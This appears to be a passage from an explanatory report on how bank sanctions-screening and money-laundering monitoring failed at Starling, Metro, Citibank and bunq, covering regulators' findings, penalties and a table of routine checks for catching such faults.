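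The notice says the setting "affected the matching" between customers and the lists. But the software had not misjudged any names, because it never compared customers with the other 3,049 entries. The recall of a whole system is again a product:

system recall = share of the list in use × share of customers screened × recall on the pairs compared

If Starling's customers who were on the sanctions list had been spread evenly across it, a perfect name matcher would have found 1.3% of them. The real share was probably higher, since people with UK ties are more likely to bank with Starling. A language model in the same position would have had the same limit.

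Counting the list entries in use would have exposed the mistake on the first day. Adding one fake customer, copied from a random list entry, would almost certainly have exposed it too, because there was a 98.7% chance that the system would fail to raise an alert. Starling had no formal method for testing the system at launch or afterwards.

The number of alerts was a later clue. From 1 July 2022 to 30 January 2023, Starling's system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers. If a bank averages five independent alerts a day, the chance of getting none on two given days is about 1 in 22,000. But Starling kept no reports on alert numbers. After it corrected the setting, it rescreened 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts.

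A chart of alert numbers might not have helped in 2017, because the mistake was there from the start and a low number would have looked normal. A new system needs an independent estimate of how many alerts to expect, for example from a trial that screens a sample of customers against the full list.

Starling paid a fine of £28,959,426 for its screening failure and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing with the FCA not to. The full amount therefore can't be attributed to the screening failure alone.

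### Metro's monitoring never received 60 million transactions

Metro Bank's failure concerned money laundering, but sanctions screening depends on similar data feeds. In June 2016 Metro began using software that looks for suspicious patterns in payments. The software accepted data on a payment only if it already had a record of the account.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Metro traces the main fault to mismatched dates. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record was dated one day after the processing day. The program that built the daily data file looked for records dated one day before the processing day, so it left the account out. The monitoring software then rejected every payment on that account until someone updated the record.

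This error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.5 million transactions. Together with other failings, it left over 60 million of Metro's transactions unmonitored, about 6% of the total, worth more than £51 billion. A more accurate model would have done better on the other 94%, but it still would not have received the unmonitored transactions.

Metro found the error in April 2019, almost three years after launch, while testing an upgrade to its main banking system. From December 2020 it also received a daily count with each data file, so that it could check an equation:

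records sent = records accepted + records rejected

The FCA believes that an effective check of this kind could have revealed the error much sooner. But the two counts can match even when monitoring fails, because rejected payments are included in the total and an account that the program never put in the file may be missing from both. A bank should therefore take its count directly from the main banking system and also limit the share of records rejected. Metro's staff looked at rejected payments only intermittently. Until December 2020, the rejected records also included internal transactions that needed no monitoring, which made it hard to see how many were customer payments.

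Repairing the damage took until March 2022. The software could not load old payments, so Metro had to recreate its monitoring rules outside it. The first attempt had a coding error and left out more than 4,000 alerts. The review eventually produced 15,108 alerts, 153 reports of suspicious activity and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. Metro's fine was £16,675,200. A bank can avoid some of this work by testing in advance whether it can run old records through its system again.

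### What to check, and how often

The table sets out checks that would catch failures like these. The intervals are suggestions for a bank that screens its customers every day.

| What to check | How often | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lists | Daily and after each update | Entries in use ÷ entries published | Anything below 100% without a recorded reason |
| Customer feed | Daily | Customers screened ÷ customers in the main banking system | A gap, or a rise in rejected records |
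| Payment feed | Daily | Share of released payments with every party screened | Any party added after screening |
| Alert numbers | Daily | Alerts per 1,000 customers or payments, for each list | A sudden fall, especially to zero |
| Alert backlog | Daily | Age of the oldest open alert | An alert older than the bank's limit |
| Thresholds and settings | Weekly and after each change | Planted cases missed, and differences from the approved settings | Too many misses, or any unapproved difference |
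| Model version | Before each change | Decisions of the old and new versions on the same cases | A listed person whom only the new version clears |
| Customer base | Quarterly | Share of customers by country, script and name origin | Growth in a group that the tests barely cover |

Most of these checks need only ordinary code that counts and compares, and they cost little beside the screening itself.

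The age of the oldest alert is more useful than the average age, because a few old alerts may barely change the average when thousands of others are closed quickly. Backlogs also grow fast. If 500 alerts arrive each day and staff can close 400, 3,000 will be waiting after 30 days, and a new alert at the back of the queue will wait more than a week.

Weekly planted cases reveal large faults quickly but small ones slowly. Suppose a model normally misses 2% of planted cases, and the bank plants 50 a week with the alarm set at four or more misses in a week. There will be about one false alarm a year. If the miss rate jumps to 10%, the alarm has about a 75% chance of going off each week. If the rate only doubles to 4%, the alarm takes about seven weeks on average to go off. Larger samples shorten the delay, and planted cases take little work when only the model has to process them.

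When the model version changes, the bank should read every case on which the old and new versions disagree, because two versions can have the same miss rate and miss different people. For example, each version might miss 10 of 500 planted cases, but the 10 missed by the new version might all be people with Vietnamese names whom the old one caught. The bank should also ask its vendor for notice of each change, since a vendor may update a hosted model without changing the model's name.

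A system can get worse even if nobody changes the software. Suppose it finds 74% of listed people with respelled Arabic names, the rate that Huyut's combined search achieved, and 99% of all other listed people. If the first group grows from 2% to 20% of a bank's listed customers, overall recall falls from 98.5% to 94%.

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its inbound cross-border payments rose from 385 a year to over a million. But it still screened existing customers only once every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was small. A customer added to the sanctions list could use the account for an average of seven days before the next check. Starling now screens daily.

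Each alarm also needs a deadline and a person with the authority to act on it. At both Starling and Metro, people knew about part of the problem long before anyone fixed it. In March 2021 the FCA told Starling that the bank was screening customers only against listed people with known UK links, almost two years before Starling found the wrong setting. At Metro, staff raised the problem of rejected records in 2017 and 2018. A steering group agreed in January 2018 to review it, but the final minutes omitted the decision, and the group did not discuss the matter again until April 2019. It seems sensible to give each check in the table a named owner and to tell the board about any alarm that stays open beyond a fixed time.

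### What Citibank's screening missed

Citibank's London branch had a wider mix of failures. On 11 August 2026 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the UK Treasury that enforces financial sanctions, imposed a £4,732,830.58 penalty on it. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) covers 970 payments worth £19.7 million, most of them made in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The table gives the main groups.

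| What went wrong | Payments | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about a sanctioned Russian's companies waited in a backlog | 242 | £5.9 million |
| The screen did not connect "PAO Sovcomflot" with "Sovcomflot", and manual steps were slow | 328 | £5.4 million |
| Screening ran before the full chain of banks was in place | 33 | £4.0 million |
| Returned payments named only the next bank in the chain | 6 | £1.2 million |
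| Internal list entries lacked the codes that identify banks | 165 | £0.7 million |
| Staff decided an alert wrongly | 9 | £0.5 million |

The Sovcomflot group, about a third of the payments, did involve a matching error. Sovcomflot is a Russian shipping company, and PAO is a Russian legal form, like "plc". On the simple edit formula, "PAO Sovcomflot" and "Sovcomflot" score only 71, because the prefix adds four characters to a ten-letter name. A token-set comparison gives 100, and so does removing the legal form first. A language model would probably have recognised the prefix too, but either of these simpler methods would have been enough.

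Better matching would not have caught the payments with missing banks. In 19 of them, Citibank's software screened the payment, then automatically chose a sanctioned Russian bank to pass it on, and had no step to screen it again. In the 165 payments, the message identified the sanctioned bank only by its code, which staff had not yet added to the internal list. A language model given the same message and list entry would have had no name to compare.

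The backlog is the strongest argument for more automation, because no bank can immediately train hundreds of investigators when governments add hundreds of names to sanctions lists. But these alerts were waiting at the third level of review, where staff had to establish who owned a company. For one company, they wrongly concluded that the sanctioned man held only a minority stake. A model that cleared false alerts at the first level might have freed staff for this work, but it could not have determined who owned the companies by itself.

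While the backlog lasted, Citibank also relaxed its instructions. Before May 2022, staff had to request a restriction on any account potentially linked to a listed person once they escalated it for a final decision. After that, they had to do so only if they had evidence that the listed person owned at least 50%. OFSI considers that the change increased the risk of leaving accounts open. A bank that changes a rule to reduce its workload should test the new rule on planted cases first, as it would a new threshold.

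Even daily screening could have been too late to stop much of the £5.9 million, because about £4.3 million of it moved within 24 hours of the Russian's listing. OFSI treated the timing as strongly mitigating because it does not necessarily expect automated systems to stop payments made so soon after a listing.

OFSI set the penalty in steps:

1. The legal maximum was the greater of £1 million and half the value of the breaches, which came to about £9.86 million.
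2. OFSI put the case in its most serious category, where penalties start at 75% of the maximum or more, and chose 80%, or £7.89 million.
3. It took off 20% for disclosure and cooperation and another 20% for settling.

The result is 24% of the value of the payments. OFSI did not think Citibank intended to break the law, but it found the bank could reasonably have foreseen the faults in its systems and might have detected some of them earlier through stress tests. Citibank got less than the full 30% discount for disclosure partly because it learned of the Sovcomflot breaches only after OFSI wrote to it.

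Future penalties could be larger. According to Akin's *UK OFSI Updates Enforcement and Monetary Penalties Guidance*, OFSI announced in January 2026 that it would double the maximum to the greater of £2 million and the full value of the breach. Under the new maximum and with the same percentages, Citibank's penalty would have been about £9.5 million.

### Bunq's court victory and its later fine

Bunq, a Dutch app-based bank, won a case about its use of AI in money-laundering controls and was later fined for handling money-laundering alerts badly.

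The first dispute began in 2019, when the Dutch central bank, DNB, ordered bunq to change how it vetted customers. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and nature of each customer relationship. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, bunq gave each new customer a standard profile derived from customer data with the help of AI. A regular user, for example, was between 18 and 60, made up to 150 payments a month and held no more than €10,000. Bunq could then look for behaviour outside the profile. DNB objected that giving everyone a standard profile did not count as investigating the customer.

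On 18 October 2022 the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law sided with bunq on this point, because the law does not prescribe a method. But it upheld other parts of the order, finding that bunq had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from and that its controls on politically exposed persons were inadequate. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) says the court also found that bunq had breached its duty to identify the real owners of corporate customers. The ruling therefore supports a bank's freedom to choose its tools, but is not a general approval of bunq's controls or of AI.

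On 6 May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million over its monitoring of four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), the bank investigated signs of possible crime too shallowly or not at all, and could not explain why it had reported some transactions to the authorities but not similar ones.

DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025) is its decision on Bunq's objection. Bunq said that it monitored payments with a combination of rules and machine learning, that no system catches everything, and that it could miss fewer cases only by accepting more false alerts. DNB agreed that no system catches everything, but said that careful review of the alerts should make up for some of the misses. An analyst who looks at a customer's whole history can notice a suspicious payment that raised no alert. But this works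 only if the customer has triggered at least one alert, and the system had raised none for one of the four customers, a young woman with an unusual pattern of payments.

The dispute over records matters for any bank that automates reviews. Bunq said that its analysts had assessed every alert, often in batches, but had not always recorded their reasons. DNB could not match the batches to the alerts in bunq's earlier files. Some alerts from 2021 were still open in mid-2022. In one case, an analyst's note described a payment to a private individual as a regular business expense. DNB held that the bank bears the risk of its own poor records. A language model could easily write a fuller note for every alert, but a fluent note that misdescribed a payment in the same way would be no better.

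DNB rejected the objection on 14 October 2025, and bunq appealed to the courts on 24 November. DNB's last update, on 18 December 2025, listed the appeal as pending.

A similar combination of faults led to another Dutch fine in 2026. DNB (2026) fined the payment company CCV €2.65 million because its monitoring system had not worked properly for a long time and its staff had not sufficiently investigated the alerts the system did raise.

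### What the European figure counts

In July 2025 the EU's banking authority reported that more than half of the submissions to its EuReCA database pointed to misuse of compliance technology as a cause, "at least in part", of serious failures (EBA, 2025). This figure is not a failure rate, though people can easily mistake it for one. The EBA's press release, *Careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering*, says more loosely that over half of the serious failures reported to the database involved such misuse.

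The database contains failures that came to supervisors' attention, not all the systems in use, so the EBA's figure does not show how common such failures are among firms that use the software. In an invented example, 1,000 firms use compliance software, and supervisors report 20 serious failures, 11 of which involve misuse of the software. Misuse accounts for 55% of the reported failures, but only 1.1% of the firms had such a failure. If supervisors had reported 200 failures and 110 involved misuse, the share would still be 55%, but the rate among firms would be 11%.

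It also covers all compliance technology, including simple rules and list searches, so it gives no separate figure for AI. "At least in part" can include cases where bad management was the main cause. If nearly every firm uses such technology, it will contribute to many failures even if it prevents more than it causes.

The figure supports the narrower conclusion that when compliance fails badly, the way a firm used its software is often one of the reasons. The EBA blames a lack of in-house expertise, poor governance and too little oversight, which fits Starling and Metro well.

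### When the vendor's system fails

A bank that buys its screening from a vendor still answers to the regulator for what the product misses. On 19 May 2026 OFSI penalised a bank over two payments for a company that a sanctioned person had recently acquired. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) explains that the bank had screened the company, but the system raised no alert because the vendor's data did not include the new ownership. In the United States, Apple and Cobham also paid settlements even though their search software had failed to find the listed company.

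Whether a bank can recover any of its loss from the vendor depends on their contract and the law that governs it. The contract can also give the bank what it needs to find faults early, such as the number of entries and owners in the data, the date of the last update, notice of new versions and permission to test the system with planted cases. The bank should also compare a sample of the vendor's ownership data with company registers, because screening a planted person on the sanctions list would not reveal that a real company's owner is missing from the data.

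British authorities increasingly judge whether controls work as well as whether they exist. In its February 2022 letter to thousands of firms, the FCA asked senior managers to make sure that screening systems were adequately tested. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* says that the regulator has since added lessons from Starling's case to its Financial Crime Guide. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) says that OFSI also looks at how well controls work, including how firms configure their screening data. OFSI drew these lessons from the case of the unusual spelling, in which Bank of Scotland received a £160,000 penalty for processing 24 payments for a listed customer, according to HSF Kramer's *OFSI imposes monetary penalty for breach of financial sanctions*.

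British industry guidance, which the FCA takes into account, also says that firms should understand how an automated monitoring system works and why it raises alerts. That is easy for a rule based on dates but hard for a language model, whose stated reasons may not be the real ones. The best substitute is probably to test how the model's decisions change when the facts change, and to record the results.

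In the EU, the duty of meaningful human intervention will apply from July 2027, adding to the expertise and oversight the EBA already expects of firms. In the US, OFAC expects firms to record how they cleared an alert, and it told users of its own search tool to repeat their tests when the algorithm changed. A bank that keeps dated results from the checks in the table would have useful evidence for any of these authorities.

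The regulators traced the failures at Starling, Metro and Citibank to settings, data feeds and staff decisions, not to a language model. These cases provide little evidence about how safe such models are, because most of the conduct took place before banks began to try them on alerts. Penalties also come years after the failures. Metro's monitoring began to miss transactions in June 2016, and the bank was fined more than eight years later. Citibank was penalised about four years after most of its breaches. At that pace, a penalty for an alert that a language model wrongly cleared in 2026 might not come until 2030 or later.

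By then, the vendor may have withdrawn the model. To explain the decision, the bank would need to have saved the customer's record and the list entry as they stood at the time, the instructions it gave the model, the model's version and its full answer.
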